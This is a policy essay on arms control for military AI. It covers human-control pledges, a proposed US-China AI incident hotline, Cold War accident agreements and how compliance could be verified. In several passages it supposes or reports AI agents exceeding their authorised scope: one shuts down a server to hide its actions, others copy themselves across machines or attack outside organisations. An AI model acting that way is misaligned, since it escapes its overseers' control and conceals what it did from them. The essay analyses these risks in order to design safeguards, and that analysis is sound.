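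An operation can also become more dangerous after a person has approved it. An agent ordered only to copy files might shut down a server to hide what it had done. The operation would still satisfy Bessent's third version, because a human was involved when it began, even though nobody ordered the dangerous step. His second version would be more useful here because it would require someone to control the agent while it worked.

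A missile attack can leave a ship's crew too little time to approve each defensive shot. A missile that crosses the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds. If eight missiles come at once and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, approving them all takes two minutes, by which time the missiles have hit. Few navies would accept a rule that required an officer to approve every shot, and most people would not call a ship's self-defence a major military action.

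An interceptor that defends a whole country from long-range missiles flies much further than a short-range one, and a rival's radar crews might mistake it for an attack if it headed towards their territory. A commander cannot tell from the word "major" alone which of the two kinds of defence the leaders had in mind. The United States and China could therefore exempt short-range defence explicitly, as the Pentagon already does in its review process, and require a person to approve each long-range interceptor.

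When a government authorises a response in advance, the human part of the phrase is unclear. Suppose a government switches on a fully automatic version of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, on Monday, and the system fires on Thursday. Firing is obviously a major action. The government could argue that humans were involved because its leaders switched the system on. A critic would answer that no human decided when to fire.

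The 2024 wording has the same weakness, since the leaders could claim that they made "the decision to use nuclear weapons" on Monday. Governments could close this gap by promising that a person will confirm any nuclear launch after the event that triggers it. That promise would rule out the fully automatic version. The version with a duty crew might comply, but states would still have to agree on how much freedom the crew had to refuse.

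A vague promise can be worth making, because insisting on definitions may prevent any agreement, and a loose promise can lead to a stricter one. The United States and China could keep the general sentence and add a short list of examples that both regard as forbidden. They would not have to settle every case, and negotiating the list would show each where the other disagreed.

### A channel for AI incidents

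A promise of human control does not help once an agent has done something that nobody ordered. The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China is aimed more directly at that problem. Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both are political commitments, and neither forbids any use of AI.

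Shortly before that agreement, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made more specific proposals. Both researchers took part in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts. The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals.

Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different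 amounts of autonomy.

These red lines are clearer than "major military actions" because they name targets. If both sides agreed that intrusion counts as an attack, a cyber agent that entered a nuclear command network without a human order would cross them even if it damaged nothing. Both sides would also have to know which networks the rule protects. If China listed the networks that serve its nuclear forces, it would give the United States a list of targets, but without that list American operators would have to guess. Each country could partly solve this by separating its nuclear networks from its conventional ones, which would make accidental intrusion less likely even without a list.

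A more serious gap is that the rules on cyberattacks restrict only what AI may do without a human. A general could order an AI-enabled attack on a rival's nuclear command network without breaking Sisson's rule or Jiang's red line on command systems. The rival would probably find a deliberate attack more frightening than an accident. A ban on all attacks on nuclear command networks, including those ordered by humans, would protect both countries better. Military planners on each side might resist it because they would lose a way to disrupt the other's forces in a war.

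A red line can't guarantee how an agent will behave, either. A government can sincerely promise that its AI will never attack a command network and then lose control of an agent that does. Jiang's hotline is meant to let that government tell the other that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other treats it as an act of war.

Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on existing lines in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". The experts in the dialogue fear incidents that leave only minutes to respond. For a line to help in that time, duty officers on both sides would need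 advance permission to send a few prepared messages, such as "we did not order this and are trying to stop it".

The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a deliberate attacker has every reason to send the same one. Suppose that before any message arrives, an intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. A government whose agent had got loose would send the message 90% of the time, and a deliberate attacker would send it 50% of the time. After the message, the chance that the intrusion was accidental is

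(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

or 64%, which might not be enough to stop a nervous leader from retaliating. Now suppose that the sender also has to shut the agent down and hand over a record of its actions. If a deliberate attacker would do that only 5% of the time, and an innocent government still would 90% of the time, the figure rises to about 95%. The two countries should therefore agree beforehand on what evidence would accompany a message, as well as on who answers the telephone.

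The government responsible must first notice the incident. OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and an armed force might be just as slow to discover what its agent had done. The channel should therefore let the victim ask "Is this yours?" without making an accusation.

Each country would also need an office to run the channel. China's foreign ministry has assigned AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. In Washington, responsibility is divided among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, so a Chinese officer might reach someone who had never heard of the operation in question.

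### Declarations on responsible use

Larger groups of states have made promises about military AI in general. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

The declaration commits those states to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and train operators to recognise automation bias. It also addresses rogue AI action more directly than any of the nuclear statements do. Endorsing states should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. A navy would break this promise if it put an agent on its networks with no means of stopping it, but could claim to keep the promise even if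 nobody had practised using the off switch.

The first version of the declaration repeated the 2022 promise about human control of nuclear decisions, but the final version left it out. A nuclear-armed state that endorses the final version therefore makes no specific commitment about nuclear weapons.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states including the United States and China supported a general call for responsible use. In Seoul the following year, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which included the 2022 nuclear wording. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

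As the texts became more specific, they lost the support of the states whose conduct matters most, though the change of government in Washington also contributed to this. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in November 2025 in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The committee approved the 2025 text by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The other votes against it came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

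That text encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026 to discuss them, without prohibiting anything. The American delegation nevertheless argued that it "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance and centralised control of a critical technology. The United States is therefore unlikely to accept inspections or a treaty soon. It may be more open to a bilateral arrangement with China, which would give no authority to an international body.

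### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have come closest to binding law on military AI in their talks on lethal autonomous weapons. They have held these talks for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind the states that chose to join it.

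In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in favour. A month later, the members of the convention held a five-day review conference in Geneva. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, they agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. For now, the mandate does not ban any weapon or require any state to accept a treaty.

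The two results differ in large part because the two bodies take decisions differently. The First Committee votes, so 163 states can easily defeat a handful of opponents. In the convention, which works by consensus, one government can block a text that all the others want by formally objecting. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left its future legal force open.

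Consensus also gives opponents a reason to compromise. If the talks had collapsed, supporters of a treaty could have asked the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote, and neither the United States nor Russia could have stopped them. Opponents may have preferred two more years of talks in Geneva. That would explain why they accepted work on an "instrument" but refused to call it a treaty, though their actual reasons are unknown.

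Supporters want binding rules because they think some autonomous weapons are unacceptable however carefully an army uses them. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit those that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under its proposal, a state could still use an automated gun against incoming missiles, but could not release a swarm of drones to hunt for soldiers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has argued that humans must always keep authority over life-and-death decisions. He wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but they missed that target.

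The United States has long replied that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. An army must distinguish soldiers from civilians whether or not its weapons are autonomous. American officials also argue that better-guided weapons can reduce civilian deaths, and that a ban could block that benefit. Trump has added another objection, warning that broad restraints could give China an advantage in the AI race.

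Russia has likewise argued for years that existing law is sufficient, and that states cannot sensibly ban a class of weapons before agreeing how to define it. France's ethics committee and the Pentagon would indeed classify the same drone differently. But states could regulate particular features without settling what counts as "autonomous", for example by requiring that an operator can always call off an attack, or by limiting how long a weapon may search for targets.

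Existing law may not be enough to govern autonomous weapons. Under the laws of war, the legality of an attack depends on what commanders knew and intended, and an autonomous weapon may do something that no commander intended. An investigator could then find an unlawful result with nobody clearly to blame. A rule on how predictable a weapon must be would apply before anyone used the weapon, so it would not depend on proving intent afterwards.

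Even a strong protocol would not cover much of the danger to human survival. The convention covers conventional weapons, so an automatic system for launching nuclear missiles would fall outside it. AI that only advises a leader and an agent that repairs military networks would probably fall outside it too. The protocol would have the most effect on large swarms of anti-personnel drones, where it could discourage companies from mass-producing a weapon that a terrorist might later steal or buy.

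The expert group is due to finish around the end of 2028. If its members still cannot agree on whether the rules should be legally binding, supporters of a treaty will have to choose between a weak text that the United States and Russia accept and a strong one negotiated elsewhere without them. The strong text could bind more than a hundred countries, but not the armed forces most able to build these weapons.

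## How existing arms control regimes compare

Arms control agreements have three purposes. Some limit the weapons a state may keep, as New START did for American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. Others try to stop weapons from spreading, which is the main purpose of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A few lesser-known agreements try to prevent accidents, unauthorised use and the misunderstandings that may follow, without requiring states to give up any weapons.

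Accident-prevention agreements are the closest match to the problem of rogue or unauthorised military AI, because they address the danger that a government loses control of something it owns and a rival mistakes the result for an attack. A treaty that allows each side 1,550 warheads does not stop an officer from firing one without permission. Non-proliferation can help keep AI models from terrorists, but a military agent that exceeds its authorised scope belongs to a state that is entitled to have it.

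They are also easier to negotiate, because neither side has to give up a weapon and neither gains from a nuclear war that nobody ordered. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for such steps, which make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their forces.

### The 1971 agreement, article by article

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, which has nine short articles, on 30 September 1971. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where a special working group dealt with nuclear incidents alongside the main negotiations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*.

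Article 1 commits each country to maintain and improve its arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary". That phrase lets each government set its own standard. American Minuteman crews held the codes to unlock their own missiles until about 1977, six years after the signing, and Article 1 did not require the United States to change this sooner.

Article 2 requires the two countries to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. This is a remarkable promise, because keeping it means a nuclear power must tell an enemy during an emergency that its own controls have failed.

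Article 3 requires the two countries to notify each other when a missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with the system or its communications, if either event could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 4 requires advance notice of any missile launch that will go beyond a country's own territory towards the other. Article 5 requires each country to act in ways that make misinterpretation less likely in other unexplained nuclear incidents, and allows it to offer or request information.

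The remaining articles are procedural. Article 6 assigns urgent messages to the hotline, Article 7 provides for consultations and amendments, Article 8 sets no end date, and Article 9 brought the agreement into force on signature. The agreement provides for no inspections or penalties.

These rules would cover only part of an AI incident. Suppose an American AI agent, released to defend a military network, strays into a Russian missile-warning system and slows it down. Article 2 would not apply, because no nuclear weapon is at risk of exploding. Under Article 3, Russia should report the interference once it notices. The American operators might know sooner, but they would have no equally clear duty to report it.

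An AI supplement could extend Article 2 to agents. If an agent had gone beyond its authorised scope and might reach another country's NC3, the country that owned it would have to notify the other and try to stop the agent. This would be harder than dealing with a single warhead, because the agent may have copied itself to several machines. China would also have to join, since the agreement binds only the United States and Russia.

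Little is publicly known about how Washington and Moscow have used the 1971 agreement. Moscow apparently did not tell Washington about the 1983 false alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected, although Article 3 arguably covered it, and the incident became public only after the Cold War. Once its own officers have resolved a fault, a government has little reason to embarrass itself by reporting it. Governments would probably also be reluctant to report near misses under an AI agreement.

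### The hotline and how leaders have used it

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exchanged messages through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some took many hours to arrive. The United States proposed a direct link that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and it was working by the end of August, less than a year after the crisis (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*).

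The hotline between Washington and Moscow began as a pair of teleprinter circuits, with the American end in the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two governments decided against a voice line because leaders would have had to rely on rapid translation, whereas a written message let them read carefully before answering. A message took a few minutes to send, and the recipients then had to decode and translate it. Satellite circuits, fax and finally email replaced the teleprinters.

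The best-documented case is the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides and exchanged 20 messages over the hotline. President Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted a ceasefire. Kosygin complained that Israel was still fighting, and then threatened military action. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse for a time.

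Later presidents also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". President Carter sent a harsh message after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Obama warned Russia in 2016 against using hackers to disrupt the American election, as Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* notes.

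No government has published a list of the hotline's uses, so the full record is uncertain. The historian Bernd Greiner, quoted in DW's *Ukraine war*, believes that officials only tested the hotline and that leaders used the ordinary telephone in real crises. The declassified messages from 1967 are strong evidence that he is wrong about that year's war. But he may be right that people exaggerate the hotline's role, since neither side used it in the tense weeks before the fighting began.

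The hotline might also fail when leaders needed it most. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". For AI incidents, its slowness is a more immediate problem. Several minutes for sending and translation, plus the time a leader needs to compose an answer, would use up most of a ten-minute warning.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988, may be a better model for reporting AI incidents than the hotline between heads of state. Their staff regularly exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require, over a separate link. An officer who already sends his counterpart routine notices would find it easier to report a rogue AI agent than one who has to go through a head of state first.

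### Rules for ships and command networks

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best public record of any of these measures. In the 1960s, Soviet and American ships deliberately bumped one another, and aircraft staged mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes over an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions and kept it from attracting much political attention.

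*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the rules that the US and Soviet navies agreed in 1972. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, and a ship that watches another must not endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots must approach ships with caution and may not perform aerobatics over them. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and the two navies meet once a year to review them. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that also protects non-military ships from simulated attacks.

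Within two years the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. Relations between the superpowers were also improving at the time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the agreement alone. The agreement faced a harder test during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when nearly 150 Soviet and American warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides. No serious incident occurred between them.

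The annual reviews mattered as much as the rules. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the agreement around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing that year's review in protest, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), but a Pentagon lawyer persuaded them that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow, discussed the incidents and skipped the lavish parties. In 1983 the Secretary of the Navy said that when the Americans had raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped".

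The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement gave military professionals a way to deal with dangerous incidents even when their governments were barely cooperating on anything else. It did not end such incidents. Soviet ships bumped American ones off Crimea in 1988, and Russian attack aircraft flew low over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in 2016. Washington and Beijing could similarly protect an AI incident channel by leaving it to technical officers and keeping its meetings going during disputes over chips or Taiwan.

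In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels. It could, for example, require a robot patrol boat to keep a minimum distance from other ships and give a recognised signal before using force. A rival captain could measure the distance by radar without knowing anything about the boat's software. But an overnight software update could change how the boat behaves.

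Pedrozo opposed a US-China version of the 1972 agreement. Some of his objections are dated, such as that China lacked a global navy and would gain prestige from the deal, but his point about who would be bound still matters. Most harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered. An AI agreement that covered only armed forces would have a similar gap, because the agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 belonged to AI companies.

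A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is even closer to this subject because it covers interference with command and control networks. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) defines this interference as anything that hampers, interrupts or limits the systems used to control a country's forces. If one side's personnel detect interference and suspect the other side, they may inform it. If the other side finds that its own activities are responsible, it must quickly stop them.

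This procedure would suit incidents involving a stray AI agent well, because it applies whether or not anyone ordered the interference. But it covers only peacetime interference between forces operating near each other, and only if the interference could injure people or damage equipment. It was designed more for radio jamming within range of a ship or aircraft than for an intrusion from another continent. An agent that quietly copied files from a nuclear command network would probably not break the rule. A modern version could drop the proximity condition and count any unauthorised entry into NC3 as interference.

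### Treaties that limit weapons or stop their spread

The better-known treaties depend much more on counting and inspection. The table compares four of them with the present position on military AI.

| | What it controls | How states count it | Who inspects | Response to a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Who may have nuclear weapons, and nuclear material in states without them | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | International Atomic Energy Agency | Report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Nine nuclear-armed states, four of them outside the treaty |
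| New START (2011–2026) | American and Russian strategic nuclear forces | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in total | The two countries, up to 18 times a year each | Talks, then suspension or withdrawal | Both sides met the limits in 2018; inspections stopped in 2020 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Toxic chemicals made or kept as weapons | Tonnes of declared chemicals | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the UN | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
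| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Germs and toxins with no peaceful justification | No agreed count | Nobody | Complaint to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining |
| Military AI | Nothing by treaty; political promises cover some uses | No agreed unit | Nobody | Diplomatic protest | Promises since 2022, with no agreed way to judge compliance |

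New START could set exact limits because missiles, bombers and submarines are large, expensive and slow to build. Even so, the treaty depended on political goodwill. The Covid-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine kept them from resuming normally. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains that each country then had to rely largely on its own intelligence. Although satellites can still count missile silos, they cannot show what software a command centre is running.

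A treaty on military AI would most closely resemble the Biological Weapons Convention. Whether a tank of bacteria is part of a weapon or a vaccine depends on its owner's purpose, and the same is true of much AI software. The Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, which shows how badly a treaty can fail when it defines violations by purpose and has no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories, so civilian use does not in itself rule out inspection.

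None of these treaties covers an authorised weapon that does something nobody ordered. Even if New START were still in force, the United States and Russia could obey every limit in it while connecting an unreliable AI agent to their missile forces.

### What makes arms control succeed

Lamberth and Scharre studied past attempts to restrain weapons, from papal bans on the crossbow to modern missile treaties. They conclude that success depends on whether states want restraint and whether they can achieve it.

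How much states want to control a weapon depends on its military value weighed against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones by almost any measure, yet states have banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are far more useful to them. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof separately found that a weapon's effectiveness is the greatest obstacle to controlling it, according to Lamberth and Scharre's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the American research institute CNAS.

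Reciprocity also matters, because states keep a rule largely for fear that a rival will respond in kind if they break it. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They think a treaty's legal status has little effect on its success, which is somewhat encouraging because every existing commitment on military AI is political rather than legally binding.

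Whether states can achieve restraint depends on four practical conditions:

- The rule draws a clear line.
- States can reliably keep it.
- Each can tell whether the others are keeping it.
- Not too many states have to agree.

A rule can collapse when states cannot reliably keep it, as happened between Britain and Germany in 1940. Both had avoided bombing each other's cities until August, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. An AI agent that entered a rival's command network by mistake could end an agreement in the same way.

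A rule on a new technology can also fail because of its wording. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany could claim to comply when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoids this mistake by prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power. A rule about AI would likewise last longer if it required a person to confirm every nuclear launch than if it banned a particular kind of model.

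These conditions work better as a checklist than as a way to predict success. Nobody can measure a weapon's "horribleness", and once states have given up a weapon, it is easy to conclude that it wasn't very useful. The military value of AI is even harder to judge while armed forces are still learning what it can do.

### Three candidate rules

The table applies these conditions to a ban on giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, a ban on AI attacking a rival's NC3 without a human order, and a ban on all military AI.

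| Condition | No AI launch authority | No autonomous attack on NC3 | No military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states would give up | Little | Some speed in cyber operations | A great deal |
| Clear line? | Mostly | Only if states know which networks it protects | No |
| Can states reliably keep it? | Yes | No, because an agent may exceed its scope | Hardly, because AI is part of so much ordinary software |
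| Can rivals detect a breach? | Hardly | They may notice the attack, but not whether a person ordered it | Hardly |
| Who must agree? | Nine nuclear-armed states | Those nine and other states with strong cyber forces | Nearly every state |

The ban on AI launch authority is the most promising, even though, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. The same problem would ruin a treaty on missile numbers, because a state could gain an advantage by secretly building more. But a state gains little by secretly letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons and takes on most of the risk of a malfunction itself, so its leaders have good reason to keep the ban whether or not their rivals do.

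The exception is a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders. It might value automatic retaliation, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. Such a system deters rivals only if they know about it, so the government would want them to know, and a breach might not stay hidden for long. The government could also provide for retaliation by delegating authority to human officers, which has its own dangers but would not break the rule.

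The ban on autonomous attacks on NC3 has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The victim might detect a violation by finding the intrusion in its network, but a state could violate the ban unintentionally. The victim would also struggle to prove that no person had ordered the attack.

States could make this rule easier to check by banning all interference with NC3, including attacks that people order. Investigators would then have to establish only who was responsible for an intrusion, which is already hard, and not what anyone intended. But fewer states would accept the wider ban. Either version would need a procedure for accidents, like the one in the 1989 agreement. Without it, the first stray agent could destroy the rule, as the stray bombers destroyed an earlier one in 1940.

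A complete ban on military AI fails nearly every condition. Simple bans have a better record in wartime than rules with exceptions, but a ban on AI would not be simple. Soldiers know what gas is, whereas governments disagree about what counts as AI. Under Saltini's definition, a ban would outlaw software that has supported missile warning for decades. It would also remove software that could filter out false alarms. Lamberth and Scharre compare a total ban to 19th-century states agreeing on "no industrialization".

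The first two rules would be easier to adopt now than later. It is easier to ban something before armed forces depend on it, and no government is known to have given a modern AI model the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cyber agents are spreading faster, so there may be less time to restrict them.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against using nuclear history as a guide to AI. Supporters of the comparison see a similar race between great powers, each afraid of falling behind. Scientists who had worked on nuclear weapons warned about them and helped to design safeguards, as some AI researchers are trying to do now. The NPT also shows that a global rule can take hold slowly. States agreed on it about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons, and it has since made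 acquiring them shameful as well as difficult.

Critics reply that AI and nuclear weapons have little in common. Governments own nuclear weapons and keep them locked away, while private companies develop most advanced AI and sell it to millions of people. Once someone has built an AI system, others can often copy or adapt it cheaply. States also agree on what a nuclear explosion is, but not on which of AI's many dangers to tackle first. Some experts add that talk of human extinction distracts from more likely harms, such as failures in AI that runs national infrastructure.

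The NPT was also a bargain. Most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. A similar bargain for military AI is hard to imagine, because the leading powers are not offering to give it up and could not share civilian AI without sharing much of what a military needs.

Lamberth and Scharre prefer a comparison with the period from 1868 to 1938, when the leading military powers met more than 15 times to discuss limits on submarines, aircraft, gas and other products of industrialisation. The powers controlled particular uses of chemistry and engines rather than the technologies themselves. The comparison fits AI better as a technology, but the precedent is discouraging because many of those limits collapsed in war.

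The critics are mostly right about treaties that count weapons or stop their spread. Their objections are much weaker against agreements to prevent accidental war, which depend on a shared fear of unwanted war, not on weapons being hard to copy. Where AI affects nuclear forces, these agreements can apply directly. Article 3 of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement, for example, covers interference with a missile-warning system whether a saboteur, a solar storm or an AI agent causes it.

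McNamara also recommends graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a Cold War idea in which one power takes a modest step without waiting for an agreement, invites others to match it, and keeps trying if they are slow to respond. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to begin, because it emphasises military advantage less than the United States, China and Russia do. For nuclear command, though, the first step would have to come from a state with nuclear weapons. France could, for example, publish the test it applies before connecting any AI system to its nuclear forces.

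### Where the treaties stand in late 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it never received an answer. On 20 October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the absence of any treaty framework "extremely dangerous", according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Both countries can now deploy more warheads, and neither has a right to inspect the other's.

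Washington wants a better agreement that includes China. In August an unnamed source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). China refuses to join for now because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants any future deal to take account of British and French weapons. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and said in March that it would stop publishing the arsenal's size.

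Three days before the November summit in Shenzhen, the American ambassador to NATO said that a treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). The summit's declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but not negotiations on limits. Adding countries also makes a deal much harder, because every pair of countries has a relationship to balance. Five countries make ten pairs, and a limit that reassures one pair may alarm another.

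The NPT is in better condition, though its members are deeply divided. Their review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus for the third time in a row. In October a UN committee approved a Japanese resolution calling on the nuclear powers to meet their duty to negotiate disarmament. Jiji Press (2026) reports that 150 countries voted for it and seven against, including China and Russia, while the United States and France were among 25 that abstained. Neither the treaty nor inspections of civilian nuclear sites depend on the review conference succeeding. But states without nuclear weapons may become less willing to accept new restrictions, including on AI, from powers they believe have broken the original bargain.

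The accident agreements were separate from New START and did not expire with it. The 1971 agreement has no end date, and a 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches reaffirms the 1971 obligations (text reprinted in Russian Life, 2009). It is less clear how well the arrangements still work. The American and Russian navies held their annual review in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021), but it is uncertain whether they have met since the invasion of Ukraine.

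If the dialogue promised in Shenzhen takes place, the 1971 agreement would be a good starting point. The three governments could extend it to China and add a duty to report AI agents that threaten nuclear command networks. China's main objection to a new treaty would not apply, because no country would have to count or reduce its warheads.

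## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. The promises about military AI make no provision for it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, finds no agreed definitions of how states may use AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce human control. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen that November did not change this.

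### What an inspector would have to establish

If two nuclear-armed states agreed on a rule of "no AI in the launch decision", they would first have to settle where the decision begins. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States promised in May 2026 to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. To check that promise, an inspector would have to examine warning centres and planning staffs. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024 covers only the decision to use the weapons, so an inspector could start at the point where someone gives the order.

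Russia says human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. But it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "predictability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Without a term of this kind, inspectors would have no test for compliance.

Even on the narrowest reading of the rule, an inspector would need to establish four things:

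- which routes a valid launch order can take to a weapon
- that no AI system on any of those routes can create or release an order by itself
- that the people on those routes are able to refuse
- that all this will still be true after the inspector leaves, including in a war

The inspector could not be sure that the list of routes was complete, since American NC3 alone comprises more than 200 systems. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI in conventional platforms and sensors outside the nuclear chain can also shape what leaders believe. Including those systems would make the list much longer.

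The inspector would also have to know which software counts as AI, and governments disagree on this. Participants at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) discussed uses ranging from predictive maintenance to launch authority, and knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. If a state has no agreed test for its own systems, a foreign inspector is unlikely to have a better one.

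Wartime compliance is particularly hard to check because a state can build a system that stays off in peacetime. An inspector who visited a modern version of Perimeter on an ordinary day would find people in charge of everything.

### Why sampling works badly for software

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so they choose some at random. Suppose that 100 sites handle launch orders, five of them break the rule, and inspectors visit ten. The chance that they visit at least one of the five is

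1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.42

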